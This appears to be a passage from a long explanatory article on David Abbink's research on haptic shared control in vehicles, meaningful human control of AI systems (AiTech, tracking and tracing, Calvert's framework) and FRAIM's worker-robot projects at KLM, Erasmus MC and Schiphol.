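De Winter doubts that better models will solve the problem, because no system can always predict what a driver intends. He, Abbink and Petermeijer debated the issue in lectures for about ten years before publishing their arguments. De Winter notes that commercial lane-keeping systems received lower trust ratings than adaptive cruise control, partly because drivers found them uncomfortable. He also considers the gains over manual steering small in tasks that full automation performs even better.

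Abbink replies that shared control should mainly keep drivers involved so that they can catch errors, and that accuracy is secondary. He cites a simulator study by Flemisch and others in which a sensor failed silently just before a curve. The drivers with haptic support stayed on the road, while all those who had been supervising automation went off it. De Winter counters that sensors rarely fail this way just before a curve.

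His strongest numbers concern emergency steering. He used collision rates from a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and others to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation chose correctly 99% of the time. The estimates were 10 with full automation, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. Abbink excludes emergency systems from the comparison because they handle cases beyond human ability. The exclusion is consistent with the 2018 definition, but it is hard to defend for steering because his own laboratory had tested haptic support for evasive manoeuvres.

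Much of the disagreement depends on who is responsible. Abbink accepts traded control once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility while it is active. Until then, he argues, a driver who must be ready to intervene should remain physically involved. Petermeijer proposes traded control for simple, structured roads and shared control for places where the system's limits are hard to predict. He also warns that a driver can hold the wheel without paying attention. On a test track, he and others used the same algorithm for both methods to guide a car close past a parked one. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. They preferred shared control, even though they felt the wheel push back.

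### A haptic pedal against phantom traffic jams

Direct comparisons like this are uncommon, but *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (Koerten, Abbink and Zgonnikov, 2022) reports one using a gas pedal. Phantom jams form without an accident or bottleneck. In dense traffic, small changes in speed grow as each driver reacts to the car ahead, until cars have to stop. A few automated cars that drive smoothly can dissolve such a jam, and the researchers tested whether a person with a haptic pedal could do the same.

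They put 24 people in a simulator, on a ring road with 20 simulated cars and a jam already in place. Everyone drove for eight minutes with ordinary pedals, with the haptic pedal and with automated pedals. An existing algorithm calculated a target speed, and a controller translated it into a target pedal position. The haptic pedal became stiffer when the driver pressed beyond this position and slightly softer when the driver had not pressed far enough. The team had also tried feedback on the brake pedal, but people in pilot tests said it made them feel unsafe.

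The jam remained at the end of 9 of the 24 manual drives, 2 of the haptic drives and none of the automated ones. The haptic pedal also made speeds steadier, but only automation increased the number of cars passing a fixed point per minute.

At the end of the haptic and automated drives, the researchers simulated a camera that no longer detected the car ahead. The automated car accelerated, and five people crashed. Nobody crashed with the haptic pedal, although the difference in crashes was not statistically significant. The smallest gap to the car ahead was significantly larger with the haptic pedal.

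The test favoured the haptic pedal in one respect, because this failure only softened the pedal, and its designers had made the softening ten times weaker than the stiffening. A fault that made the pedal much stiffer could have had a different effect. Koerten and colleagues also caution that the cars on their ring drove at 0 to 20 km/h, far below the highway speeds at which phantom jams occur.

### Adapting to the person

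In 2011, Abbink, Mulder and Boer suggested guidance that learns the preferences of individual drivers. Researchers elsewhere are now working on related forms of adaptation. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) describes a robot controller that estimates how a person is reasoning about a shared task. In the simplest case, the person ignores the robot. The next level is a robot that chooses the best response to that person, then a person who chooses the best response to that robot, and so on.

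While the two work together, the controller compares the system's movement with what each type of person would have produced. It updates the probability of each type, giving recent movements more weight, and chooses an action based on all the probabilities. In simulations that included a robot arm moving in a plane, this resulted in a lower combined measure of task error and effort than responding only to the most likely type.

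The controller adds the human and robot commands together, so in Abbink's terms it blends them instead of sharing control through touch. The tests also used simulated people, whose behaviour came from the same family of models the controller chose from. Real operators may behave in ways that none of those models describes.

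## Meaningful human control and the future of work: AiTech and FRAIM

In the debate with De Winter, Abbink argued for shared control on the grounds that a driver who is responsible for the car should stay physically involved. By the time they published the debate, he had spent several years working with philosophers, designers and computer scientists on the broader question of what has to be true of a system, and of the people around it, before anyone can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

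### How AiTech began

The work took place in AiTech, which started when Karel Luyben, then the university's rector, asked two professors whether Delft could contribute to a joint research programme that Dutch universities had set up on the digital society. The professors were Inald Lagendijk, a computer scientist, and Jeroen van den Hoven, who works on the ethics of information technology. According to *Human control of artificial intelligence*, an article in the university's newspaper, Delta, they went round the campus and met researchers who were enthusiastic about artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these researchers weren't entirely sure how their systems worked or what an error would lead to.

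Elisa Giaccardi from industrial design and Martijn Wisse from mechanical engineering joined them, with Luuk Mur as secretary. The programme had 2 million euros, half from the university's board and half from the faculties, to pay eight postdoctoral researchers for two years. Each would split their time between two faculties. AlgoSoc's *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024) dates the launch to 2018.

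TU Delft described Abbink as a core team member in 2019 and 2020, when Lagendijk was scientific director, and Abbink later took over that post. Delta's account of the founding doesn't mention him, so "co-founder" would be too strong. The programme of TU Delft's *1st AiTech Symposium*, held on 26 September 2019, lists a talk by Abbink on engineering systems under meaningful human control. Erwin Boer, who had led the Nissan pedal project, was one of the keynote speakers.

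The Centre for Meaningful Human Control, which Abbink has co-directed since 2024, combines the work of AiTech and an NWO project on automated driving that ran from 2017 to 2021. TU Delft reported that about 100 people came to the opening. Speakers included a member of the European Parliament and people from the Netherlands Court of Audit and the Dutch vehicle authority. Deborah Forster, a cognitive scientist and another of Abbink's colleagues from the Nissan project, ran a session with Nazli Cila.

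### What makes control meaningful

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The British organisation Article 36 began promoting it in 2013. Supporters argued that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer signals them to is not really in control. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) explains that many governments preferred the idea to a ban because it allowed some autonomy in weapons and nobody had to define "autonomy" first.

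Governments could agree on the phrase without agreeing on its meaning. Santoni De Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems*, tried to supply one. They drew on a philosophical theory of free will and moral responsibility, and set two conditions that an autonomous system has to meet:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
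- Tracing: it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

Delta's article describes a case in which a self-driving car makes an emergency stop because of a bump in the road, and the car behind runs into it. The road builder, the manufacturer, the software developer and the second driver could each blame someone else. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The car failed the tracking condition, since nobody involved would regard a bump as a reason for an emergency stop. Whether it also failed the tracing condition depends on whether anyone understood that the car might react this way and could have done something about it.

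"Control" means something different here than in Abbink's work on pedals, where the person with control authority was the one commanding the car. A car could in principle satisfy both tracking and tracing without a driver. Even with someone steering, it may satisfy neither if it does things the driver can't foresee. Meaningful human control therefore doesn't require haptic shared control, although sharing control may be one way to achieve it.

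### Four properties of a car under control

Engineers can't tell from the two conditions what to build. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) proposed four properties meant to help. The thirteen authors, including Abbink, Forster, Van den Hoven and Lagendijk, arrived at the properties by structured brainstorming across their disciplines. They illustrated the properties with two invented scenarios but did not test whether they work.

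In one scenario, a car can complete a whole trip by itself under normal circumstances, and the manufacturer advertises this. The driver may let go of the wheel but must supervise constantly and take over when the car flashes a message and sounds an alarm. The car doesn't check whether the driver is paying attention.

The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the roads and conditions in which their automation can work. The authors want them to also specify where and how it ought to work, given the reasons of everyone affected. These reasons could include preventing accidents, saving travel time and giving older people more independence. They can conflict, and the authors concede that the domain's boundaries will stay blurred because people disagree about morals. Software can keep a car inside a geographical area, but the authors leave decisions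 about the moral boundary to people, who may decide not to use the system at all.

Secondly, the driver and the car need compatible representations of the situation and of each other. If the driver believes the car is in charge while the car's software treats the driver as in charge, neither is controlling the car. Designers also have to decide how much the car should represent, such as whether a pedestrian's position and direction are enough or the car also needs to estimate age and intentions.

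The third property is closest to Abbink's earlier work. It uses a rule from Frank Flemisch, a researcher on human-machine cooperation:

ability ≥ control authority ≥ responsibility

People should have authority only over what they are able to do, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. The driver in the scenario has full authority, because they can brake, steer or take over at any time, and they also carry the responsibility. But passive supervision erodes ability, an objection Abbink had raised against adaptive cruise control in his thesis. The driver is then responsible for more than they are able to do, which breaks the rule even though they formally have the final say. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues name shared control as a promising way to keep ability and authority in balance, but they also mention that steering support can cause speeding.

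There is evidence that blame doesn't follow Flemisch's rule. In a 2022 paper, Niek Beckers, Abbink and others reported that people blame drivers of partially automated cars for crashes those drivers could not reasonably have avoided. Abbink and colleagues also cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car didn't brake in time and the operator didn't intervene. The court found only the operator liable, although the American transport safety board had named the company's poor safety culture as a key cause.

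The last property concerns links between the system's actions and people's decisions. A designer, manager or user who makes a morally significant decision should know at that moment that they are responsible for it. Afterwards, investigators should be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions that led to it, which requires keeping records of those decisions. The authors acknowledge that this is stricter than the original tracing condition. It is also hard to meet when dozens of people and several interacting technologies contribute to one outcome.

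Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues believe that a system completely lacking any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that having all four doesn't guarantee it. They also consider such control necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient. People can deliberately design a system to do something wrong, understand it fully and remain in control of it throughout.

### The complaint that nobody can apply it

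Critics have said for years that meaningful human control is too vague to use. Merel Ekelhof, who studied military decision-making, objected that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the conditions in which people apply them. Mary Cummings, an engineer, called the term ill-defined. She argued that automation outperforms people at some tasks and that regulators should certify it for those tasks instead of insisting on a human controller who will make mistakes.

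Simeon Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, accepts much of the complaint. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) observes that interpretations have multiplied and that the methods developed for weapons and cars are too specific to transfer easily. He derived nine principles from a review of the literature on defence, driving and healthcare. They include tracking and tracing, involving a broad range of stakeholders, making the roles of person and machine explicit, and building in backups, which the original theory didn't mention.

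His framework arranges everyone who can influence a system by their distance from it. For an automated car, the driver, the car and perhaps a remote supervisor are closest. Around them are the designers and manufacturers, the people who train drivers, and the other road users. Regulators, government and society are furthest away, but they set the limits for everyone else. Control can improve when someone further out deliberately changes the system, with a software update or better driver training, or when the driver and the car learn from experience.

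This makes the idea easier to apply, because a company could go through the framework and ask what each party knows and can change. Calvert and others have also developed a method for scoring how far each person involved with an automated car can have meaningful control. But the framework doesn't settle how much control is enough, a question Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had also left open. It also counts a car that keeps learning on the road as a possible gain in control, whereas they list learning among the reasons people lose the ability to predict what AI will do. Calvert replies to Cummings that certification is already part of meaningful human control, since the certifier is a human in the chain. That may be right, but a concept that can so easily include the alternatives proposed to it can again be criticized as vague.

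Researchers have also used information theory to quantify causal responsibility, meaning how much a person contributes to what a human-machine system does. This would be valuable for the fourth property, because it could show when someone who formally approves every decision has almost no influence on the outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider such models useful for testing hypotheses, but point out that they rest on simplifying assumptions that realistic settings don't meet. Such models also measure only a person's causal influence, not how much they understood or what they ought to have done.

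The disagreement about definitions continues in the *Research Handbook on Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Mecacci et al., 2024), which Abbink edited with Mecacci, Amoroso, Cavalcante Siebert, Van den Hoven and Santoni de Sio. The editors decided not to defend a single definition. The chapters come from philosophy, law and engineering, and cover transport, decision support, healthcare and the military. In their introduction, the editors also warn against overrating human control, because a machine can be faster and more accurate than a person and can't drive drunk. In one chapter, Ezio Di Nucci asks whether there can be too much control.

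### FRAIM and worker-robot relations

A nurse or mechanic whose employer buys a robot usually has no say in its design and little say in how it will change the job. In spring 2021, Abbink and Jaimy Siebel, then director of the Delft robotics workshop RoboHouse, started FRAIM to involve such workers from the beginning.

FRAIM's case starts with the shortage of workers in an ageing society. Companies and governments expect robots to help, but according to TU Delft, much physical work is too varied and changeable even for the robots in leading laboratories. TU Delft's *Our vision* also says that developers usually look first at whether a robot works and pays for itself. The effects on the people and the organisation appear years later, when the money is spent and changing course is difficult.

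To study this problem, Abbink and his colleagues are building a research field called worker-robot relations. It covers how workers and robots adapt to each other in real workplaces and how the organisation changes with them. His consortium has 35 researchers from Delft, Eindhoven, Twente, Rotterdam and Nijmegen. For each project, FRAIM forms a small team with an engineer, a designer, a work psychologist, an organisational scholar and a specialist in the sector, such as a nursing scientist. They visit the workplace together and treat the workers as experts on their own jobs. FRAIM calls this approach transdisciplinary because it combines academic disciplines with practical knowledge from outside the university.

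The field has its own workshop series at the main conference on human-robot interaction. *First International Workshop on Worker-Robot Relationships* (Zaga, Lupetti and colleagues, 2024) introduced the series. Cristina Zaga works at Twente, Maria Luce Lupetti was at Delft's design faculty, and their co-authors included Forster and Abbink. The third edition took place in Edinburgh in March 2026. *Third International Workshop on Worker-Robot Relations* (Tabone, Lusi and colleagues, 2026) proposed "worldbuilding", in which participants imagine a future workplace in enough detail to discuss what they would want from it.

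### Fan blades at KLM

Of FRAIM's projects, the one with the airline KLM has the most detailed published account. The project began in 2022 in KLM's aircraft engine repair department. That August, Tosca Horstink, a design student whom Abbink coached, completed a master's thesis. *Human-centered robotisation at KLM Engines* (Horstink, 2022) describes a tool that would let FRAIM and KLM explore together which parts of the work a robot could do.

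*Achieving Meaningful Collaboration* (2025), by Mol, Peternel and colleagues, again including Forster and Abbink, describes what followed. During their first visits, the researchers picked out fan blade blending, a task in which a mechanic smooths away damage on the blades at the front of the engine. It requires human expertise, but a robot might be able to help.

The team then worked in two places at once. In the laboratory, they simplified blending into a task in which a person and a robot manage force and position together, the two quantities from Abbink's master's project on the arm. They varied who did what and asked participants about their workload, acceptance of the system and wellbeing, including whether they felt autonomous and competent. The division of roles affected all three. Participants also used different strategies, so the researchers conclude that a robot should adapt to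 the individual. These are initial findings, and the paper gives no figures or information about which division of roles people preferred.

On the work floor, the team showed mechanics a prototype collaborative robot, or cobot, built to work next to people. It could share control with the mechanic and learn from demonstrations. The mechanics commented on the hardware and software and wanted a more ergonomic workstation layout. Their feedback also led to the idea of a mechanical aid that would do the job without a robot. The team started building new versions on the spot and ended up with two solutions.

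| | Mechanical aid | Cobot |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for | One type of fan blade | Different ways of working |
| Main advantage | Cheaper where a task doesn't need a robot | Workers can adjust hardware and software |
| Use in the design process | Lets mechanics show how the task should be done | Applies what the team learns from them |

To the project's credit, its roboticists built a mechanical aid that isn't a robot. A team that had only asked how to automate blending would probably not have built it. The aid also solved a practical problem of designing together, because mechanics who know nothing about robotics could handle it and point out what was wrong. The engineers could then use that feedback to improve the cobot's control.

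The project hasn't yet shown that either solution makes the job better or relieves a labour shortage. Mol and colleagues describe the work as ongoing, and they report no repair times, measurements of strain or decision by KLM to adopt either device. The wellbeing results come from a simplified laboratory task, and it isn't yet known whether they hold for mechanics who do the real job every day.

### Nurses and baggage handlers

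FRAIM then worked with nurses at Erasmus MC in spring 2023 and with baggage handlers at Schiphol airport that autumn. In 2025 Mol and colleagues said they were still exploring the method in both settings, so it is too early to judge what the workers gained. In a 2023 paper on the nursing pilot, Anne Arzberger, Zaga, Forster, Abbink and others described what helps and hinders people from different backgrounds in working together, which is a result about the method rather than nursing.

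The collaboration with Erasmus MC has lasted, though. The robotics centre that the hospital and FRAIM opened in 2026 is meant to bring robots into everyday care, according to Zorgkrant. Nursing is a hard test of FRAIM's principles because much of the work is contact with patients, which few nurses would want to hand over to a robot.

### The Stevin Prize and Abbink's view of robots

Abbink received the Stevin Prize largely for this way of working. NWO announced it on 21 June 2024, along with 1.5 million euros to fund research and apply the results. He was the second Delft researcher to win, after the microbiologist Jack Pronk in 2019, according to Delta's *Prestigious Stevin Prize for robot researcher David Abbink*. TU Delft's *Simon Stevin Premie* lists the selection criteria as 60% knowledge exchange and impact, 20% scientific quality, and 20% leadership and the ability to attract young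 researchers.

The jury praised Abbink for bringing together people from different disciplines, cultures and organisations. In its announcement, TU Delft called the projects at Erasmus MC and Schiphol successful but gave no results for either. The prize is therefore good evidence that NWO valued the approach, but weaker evidence that the approach has already improved anyone's work.

Abbink used the occasion to criticize his own field for inflated expectations of robots and for the idea that they should imitate humans. "We already have people, we should take good care of them," he said, according to TU Delft. The remark fits both the gas pedal, which left the driver in charge, and the mechanical aid at KLM. But it doesn't address the shortage of workers, which is where FRAIM's own argument begins. Abbink would presumably reply that better jobs keep workers from leaving. FRAIM does list people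 leaving physical work as one cause of the shortage, but its projects haven't yet measured whether a better-designed robot makes them stay.

The Dutch government has since given FRAIM a chance to test this on a larger scale. At an event at FRAIM, the minister of social affairs, Mariëlle Paul, announced that about 200 million euros would be available until 2030 for projects across the country to keep people in physical jobs healthy and employable. According to TU Delft Campus' *Developing technology with skilled professionals is essential for the future*, part of the money pays for a five-year alliance between FRAIM, the research organisation TNO and two ministries, which are to look for solutions that work nationally. FRAIM is already trying its method in small metal and construction companies, which have no research department to host a team of five specialists.
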